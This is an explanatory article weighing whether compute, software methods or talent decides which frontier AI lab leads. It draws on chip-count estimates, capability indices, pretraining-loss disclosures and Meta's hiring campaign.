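# Whether compute, talent or data decides which lab leads toward AGI

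## How much computing power each lab has, and what it buys

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, although companies and researchers disagree on exactly what qualifies. The companies with the most resources to pursue it are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (through its Meta Superintelligence Labs division) and SpaceXAI (Grok). SpaceXAI was an independent company named xAI until it merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, works with far fewer chips. Developers at or near the highest level of capability are usually called "frontier labs."

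AI labs compete with three main inputs. Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialized chips in data centers and the electricity to run them. Talent is the researchers and engineers who decide what to build and work out how. Data is what a model learns from, including text, images, recordings of people at work, and practice tasks with checkable answers. People who follow the industry disagree about which input decides who leads.

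Compute can mean a stock of chips or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Labs own or rent many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on that measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

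Neither count measures how well a lab uses its chips. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose one lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival uses half as much, 5 × 10²⁵, but its methods need a third of the compute to reach the same result. The rival's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ × 3, or 1.5 × 10²⁶, so it ends up with the stronger model.

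### Who leads now

A lab can lead by selling the best model, by having the best model in-house, or by improving fastest. Outsiders can measure only the first with any confidence, since they know about unreleased models mainly from what the labs choose to publish.

The broadest measure of released models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150, but acknowledges that developers can tune a model to the tests. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. By November, two newer models from the same two companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were on top. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point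 lead amounts to less than a month of progress. GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has held it for much more than three months.

The order also depends on the kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded them as it would grade staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard in November. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round with an average score of 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues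 (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore share the lead, and Google is close enough that one release could change the order.

### Counting chips from outside

Labs rarely publish a list of their chips, so analysts estimate what they have from disclosed power capacity, cloud bills and chip makers' sales figures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, also tracks construction sites through satellite images and permits. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) compares two pictures of a one-gigawatt site in Iowa taken a year apart. The site is empty in the first and has a full campus under construction in the second.

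OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips. Epoch assumes the figure most likely covers only the computing equipment, not cooling, and adjusts it to about 1.95 gigawatts to correct for rounding and reporting error. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes the chips added each year match what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier.

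An H100, together with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, which comes to about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's assumed mix of old and new chips averages roughly 890 per megawatt, which gives about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 1,950 megawatts. The estimate depends a good deal on that mix. The same power would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and 2.4 million if all were GB200s.

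Spending provides a second way to estimate the same number. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million at the going rental prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five labs in December 2025:

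| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
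| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centers |

Only OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's rows rest on fairly direct evidence. The Anthropic figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate that number, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, at 42% of OpenAI's, points to even less capacity. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by renting chips designed by Amazon and Google. One Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total above a million plausible.

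Google and Meta use only part of their computing power for frontier AI. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind got 46% of the running total, but says this involves "significant guesswork." Meta owned 2.3 million, but it used roughly half of what was running to choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

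Each lab divides its chips among experiments, final training runs for new models, and inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research of all kinds, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI had under 900,000 for making better models. Epoch thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more than that for research. Anthropic used most of its compute budget for research and training, so its disadvantage in research compute was no larger than in total compute, and perhaps smaller.

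### What changed in 2026

Epoch's estimates of each lab's computing power stop at December 2025, so later comparisons have to use spending as a proxy. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, so it is no longer far behind OpenAI.

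Anthropic's spending somewhat overstates its computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the company's amended share prospectus attributes $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute to short-term capacity, which costs more than the same chips on a long contract. Anthropic also hasn't matched OpenAI's plans for the rest of the decade. OpenAI told investors in April that it wanted 30 gigawatts by 2030. By September Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts on top of the one or two it already had, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on reporting by The Information.

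In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, would put xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic in computing power. At the end of that year, Epoch's median estimates put xAI behind both. Colossus 2 was still growing toward a target of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it may yet reach the size SemiAnalysis expected, although Anthropic now rents part of it.

In a July 2026 SemiAnalysis article, Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. With a few weeks left in the year, the projection remains untested. The total also includes the chips that rank posts and advertisements, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. When they count only the sites that SemiAnalysis assigns to Meta's frontier lab, they call Meta's training compute "comparable" to that of the other two. SemiAnalysis sells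 its data-center and spending models to subscribers and advertises them throughout the article, which gives it some interest in striking forecasts. Readers who don't pay cannot check the inputs, whereas Epoch publishes its code.

### The case that compute decides

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and capability has risen with it. A lab with more chips can train a bigger model sooner, try more ideas, and serve more customers while leaving enough compute for its researchers. Epoch estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-size training runs at once. Chips under contract to one lab are unavailable to the others, whereas researchers change employers and ideas spread.

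Many people in the industry describe compute as central to frontier AI. In its prospectus, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns that its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute." Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher." Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI has pitched its larger computing fleet to investors as an advantage over Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. Kan and colleagues write that Chinese labs are "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." Epoch AI, which has less commercial interest in the claim, calls the scaling of compute "the key physical trend driving frontier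 AI progress."

Most of these statements say that a lab needs a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim that the lab with the most compute wins. Kan and colleagues themselves list "data, talent, and compute" as the requirements for a frontier model. Predicting the order among labs that already have enormous fleets requires the stronger claim.

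### Testing it against the labs

SpaceXAI became famous for building data centers quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The deal covered all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equaled about half the computing power that Epoch estimates SpaceXAI had five months earlier. By October, the two companies' agreements came to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before January 2027, according to the interpretation of the filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

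SpaceXAI's failure to lead is only weak evidence against the view that compute decides the lead, since it had the smallest fleet of the five. Its decision to rent out chips is stronger evidence, because a company that believed chips alone would put it in the lead probably wouldn't rent so many to a competitor. The price was good, though. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) calculate in *Meta Compute* that Anthropic pays about three times as much per megawatt as other cloud providers charge, and that Google, which signed a similar deal, pays about four times as much. SpaceX also kept enough of Colossus 2 to train Grok 5 there. Still, its owners evidently thought that a large part of the fleet was worth more to Anthropic than to their own researchers.

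Anthropic's results are hard to explain if the lab with the most computing power wins. Epoch's medians give it 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, a little over half of OpenAI's total, and about two-thirds of OpenAI's total a year later. In 2026 it drew level with OpenAI on the capability index and passed it in revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players," and had earlier accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing." Kim predicted that this caution would hurt Anthropic. The company has been buying short-term capacity at a premium, but there is no sign that its competitive position has suffered.

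OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a lab with one and a half times a rival's computing power is about three and a half months ahead in compute, and even the 2.8-fold gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI is only nine months of growth. Labs also differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, and a modest difference there could cancel gaps of this size. A tenfold shortfall would be much harder to make up, but these five labs are all within a factor of three of one another, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a shortfall that large.

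### Revenue buys compute

Good models bring in revenue, which labs spend on chips, so having a large stock of chips is partly a result of leading. This also makes it harder to treat compute as the cause of a lab's lead.

The order of events at Anthropic in 2026 fits this well. Its annualized revenue jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and the big contracts came afterward: multi-gigawatt expansions at Amazon and Google in April and the SpaceX deal in May. By the end of July annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. In the third, revenue was $17 billion (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*), or about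 $1.70 per dollar of compute. A lab in that position can order more chips before it knows whether they will pay off, and lenders seem willing to help. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill of $6.8 billion exceeded its revenue of $4.5 billion, while its fleet of chips grew more than fivefold. Outside money had to cover at least the difference, and the chips were in place before sales surged. Compute helped produce the models that earned the revenue, and that revenue bought more compute, but the totals alone don't show how much each step contributed.

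Google and Meta offer a somewhat cleaner test, because advertising paid for their chips long before their AI models earned much. If compute alone decided which lab leads, these two should be in front. DeepMind has perhaps the most research compute of any lab, and it has stayed close to the top without holding it. Meta has not much less compute than Anthropic but has trailed well behind. Two companies are a small sample, though, and both have other businesses to distract them.

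A lab can turn success into more compute only while chips are for sale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows by about 2.5 times a year, which is slower than the two leaders have been growing. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total, so that within five years they use about 80% of it. Long before then, one lab could expand only if another had less compute, and the owners of the chips would have more say over who gets them. Anthropic is already exposed to this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply it and compete with it. It warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs."

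## Whether better methods make up for less compute

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026 after finishing the previous year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power. Better methods are one possible reason. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call software progress. If methods spread quickly between companies, a lab with fewer chips can reach today's frontier a little later. A lab that keeps a better method to itself could even lead with fewer chips. Labs disclose little about their methods or the size of their training runs, so outsiders mostly have to infer the effect of each from the models.

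### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from methods for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To get a model's training compute, they multiplied its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training, and then by six. They then fitted this regression:

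log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), so a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 80% becomes 1.39. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce," is the performance a developer gets beyond what its compute and release date predict. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

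Since ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds (0.789 before rounding), any other effect converts into a compute factor *M*:

*M* = 10^(coefficient/0.789)

Shared progress over the whole period added about 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.789) is about 7.5, so a developer at the start would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the end. The company effects vary more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft used its compute 60.5 times as efficiently.

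Mertens and colleagues also compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | nearly 5,000 times |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times |
| Company effect | +0.3 | 2.4 times |
| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 | divided by about 44 |
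| Total | +2.6 | about 2,000 times |

Extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. It accounts for 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's. The paper's headline figure of 80–90% comes from these two percentages.

But compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among those from major developers. Company effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. These lower figures are more relevant to comparing rival labs than the headline figure, because they describe why models differ from one another rather than how the best model became so good. Methods also matter more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% (after adjusting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold.

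The GPT-4.5 comparison relies on an estimate of the model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about two trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula above. Nearly 5,000 times as much would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the odd negative remainder would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest item, but by a smaller margin.

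### Why this doesn't rank the leading labs

The compute fleets of the five leading labs differ by no more than threefold, and a factor that dominates over a 5,000-fold range can matter much less over one that small. Mertens and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their slope allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the 2.8-fold gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI carried over fully into training runs, it would add 0.789 × log₁₀(2.8), or about 0.35, to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 80% to 85%.

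Models from the same developer differ by far more. After the regression accounts for compute and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That gap is worth about 1.27 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 80% to 93%. Some of the spread comes from models built for special purposes rather than to compete at the frontier. Even so, one poorly executed training run could easily cancel out a threefold compute advantage.

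Fleet size is also a poor guide to training compute, since a lab can use most of its chips to serve customers or run experiments. The study can't show which of the leaders has the best methods, because its estimates of the company effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rank. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its data end in March 2025, so it misses most of what has separated the leaders since then.

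### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods are worth more to a lab with more compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain. They ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result.

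Most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two individually. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that today's transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements it hadn't tested, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

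Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of that gain: the switch to transformers, and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Both improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with compute. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

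The effect is probably modest for the five leading labs. The estimated gain over an LSTM rises from about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute to 3,360-fold at 2023 levels. Over the same period, the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in all. If the gain rises steadily with compute, a lab with three times a rival's compute gets a gain about 1.6 times as large from the same methods. This is a rough upper estimate, because part of the increase came from newer methods.

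Ho has two objections to the analysis. The experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho estimates that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

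### Catching up and leading

The time a lab needs to reach today's frontier depends on its compute gap and the rate of software progress. It equals log(gap)/log(annual rate) in years. If software progress is tenfold a year, a lab with a third of the leader's training compute needs log(3)/log(10), or about 0.48 years.

| Software progress per year | Time to close a threefold gap | Time to close a tenfold gap |
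|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 3 months | 7 months |

These times assume that the trailing lab learns every new method immediately and never increases its budget. They would be longer if other labs kept their methods secret and shorter if the trailing lab bought more chips.

The lab with more compute also improves its methods. Suppose one lab trains with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁶, and after six months new methods have made both three times as efficient. The smaller lab now has as much effective compute as the larger one started with, but the larger one is still three times ahead. To overtake it, the smaller lab needs methods that the larger lab lacks and that make training more than three times as efficient, and it has to find new ones as the old ones leak out.

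Six months is also a long delay. No model stays first on Epoch's index for much more than three months, so a lab that was always six months behind would never rank first.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous for achieving a lot with little compute. Its technical report says that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, with roughly $1.6 billion spent on servers. That was perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the time, a severe shortage, but much less severe than the $5.6 million figure suggests.

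V3 was still an efficient model. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 11 to 12 times as much. If software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, five months of it would explain a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about four could be because DeepSeek was more skilled than most labs or because Meta was less skilled.

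Mertens and colleagues estimate a much less impressive company effect for DeepSeek, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers. But that figure averages over all the DeepSeek models in their data, so one unusually good model would show up mostly in the remainder.

Efficiency hasn't put DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the best score among open-weight reasoning models has risen by about 13.3 points a year. Epoch's estimates for the overall frontier range from 14 to 16.6 points a year. The gap between open models and the frontier has stayed roughly constant or slowly widened, as one would expect if open models' developers can copy methods but can't match the leaders' compute.

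### The pretraining figures of 2026

Labs first pretrain a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs used to keep their loss figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that labs should use the measure for shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

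OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but did little better, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The loss then dropped sharply, to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

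The steep decline could reflect a sudden acceleration in OpenAI's methods or, as gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*, a one-time recovery to which compute contributed substantially. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a much larger stock of chips in quick succession. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, for example because recent models train on more code. Ivanov found that open models' losses on code, web text and other material mostly move together, so the choice of code probably makes little difference.

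Anthropic's loss curve helps to decide between the explanations. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, published the curve in December in reply to OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two labs' curves are comparable, because each lab uses its own data and units. The figures here come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up by a factor of two or three, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold change. Methods may well be improving faster in general, but much of OpenAI's change looks like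 the recovery that gw describes.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. He credits algorithms for much of the recent progress and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more.

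An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Anthropic's whole fleet, which Epoch estimates at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could do that in about two and a half days. No lab would use its whole fleet this way, but all five could clearly complete a run of that size. Kaplan suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. A large fleet may therefore help a lab mainly by letting it find better methods sooner.

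Kaplan also has three objections to using loss as a shared limit. Labs could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. A cap on pretraining would push them toward heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. And loss doesn't measure what RL adds, which matters for judging who leads. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ivanov finds something similar in 19 open-weight models, where newer models with equal loss gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about half the pace of the best open models.

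The timing of reinforcement learning (RL) may explain why the lead changed hands. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by the same factor only in late 2025, but they had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either speedup, so Anthropic then caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same method, large-scale RL for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, OpenAI's head start lasted about a year and ended while OpenAI still had more chips than Anthropic.

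## Whether hiring the best researchers wins the lead

If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI led early in reasoning models because it knew what to try, and it lost that advantage once Anthropic knew too. On this view, researchers matter a great deal, but what they know soon spreads to other companies. Labs have still bet heavily on individuals. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each to rebuild its AI program.

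### How a few people could matter so much

Most research ideas fail, and testing them uses chips that the whole lab shares. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 large experiments a year, and five of them produce something useful. A research lead whose choices succeed twice as often gives the lab ten useful results, as many as it would get by doubling its compute for experiments. Researchers hired from a rival lab also know which approaches failed there. This can save their new colleagues months of work, because labs publish few of their successes and almost none of their failures.

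A single discovery can also improve everything a lab trains. About half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 went to research, so a researcher who costs $50 million a year would pay for themselves by making that research spending about 0.6% more productive. Gains of that size occur. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train language models by 1%.

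Staff still cost less than cloud computing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. For a staff of roughly 4,000, that comes to $6 billion, a little over a third of the cloud bill. Stock awards also don't use up cash.

### The case that talent decides

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a small lab called Safe Superintelligence, argues that ideas have become the scarce input. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs could count on bigger models being better, and said the field was returning to an age of research. He pointed out that the researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 chips. But he conceded that more compute helps in building the very best system, and that it sets labs apart when they all follow the same approach.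 This is a large concession, because today's leading labs seem to follow the same approach.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary advantage over rivals. He considered DeepSeek's more durable advantage to be its team and the know-how it accumulates. But in the same interview, he said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

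Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced that small, talent-dense teams are best for frontier research. He also told The Information that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted few people and many chips. His promise of the most compute per researcher follows from this, since he expects chips to attract talented researchers who will get more out of them.

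Ilya Sutskever, Liang Wenfeng and Mark Zuckerberg all had reasons to emphasize people. Sutskever's lab has far fewer chips than the leading labs, Liang can't freely buy the best chips, and Zuckerberg had plenty of chips but no leading model.

### How quickly knowledge leaves

California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave can't legally take code or documents, but they still know which experiments worked. In Britain, where the law is more permissive of noncompete agreements, Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, after which much of what they know is probably out of date.

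The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely in the case of DeepMind. Anthropic's smaller size and rapid hiring probably explain part of the imbalance. The figures predate most of Meta's recruiting campaign.

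Anthropic had the best retention and later caught up with OpenAI, which fits the view that talent decides. But success also helps a company keep its people, especially when they own shares. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of them had worked on GPT-3 and on the research showing how models improve with scale. They used that knowledge to build a competitor to OpenAI, but needed about five years and billions of dollars' worth of chips to catch up.

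OpenAI has also lost many leaders and researchers but still shares the lead. Its chief technology officer Mira Murati, its research chief Bob McGrew and Sutskever all left in 2024, and Meta hired away at least seven more researchers the following summer. OpenAI's pretraining stalled from about 2024 until early 2026, so the departures may have hurt it, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

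### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta offers the closest test of whether a company can take the lead by paying for talent. Its Llama 3 models had led the open-weight field, but Llama 4 disappointed users when it came out in April 2025, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest version.

Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis in *Meta Superintelligence*, attribute Behemoth's failure to a series of technical and management mistakes. To reduce the compute needed for long texts, Meta divided them into fixed blocks, but the start of each block had little access to what came before, so the model struggled with reasoning that ran past the end of a block. Meta apparently lacked the tests that would have revealed this in time. Partway through training, it also changed how the model assigned text to its specialized components, and switched to data from its own web crawler before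 its staff had learned to clean that data at scale. Researchers pursued several competing directions, and no leader chose between them.

SemiAnalysis reconstructed this from the outside and presents it as its own belief. If it is roughly right, more chips wouldn't have prevented most of the mistakes, but people who had already trained a frontier model might have. Experienced teams can still misjudge a model, though. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI's staff thought GPT-4.5 was generalizing unusually well, until they found that some of the private code they were testing it on had been copied from public sources and the model had memorized it.

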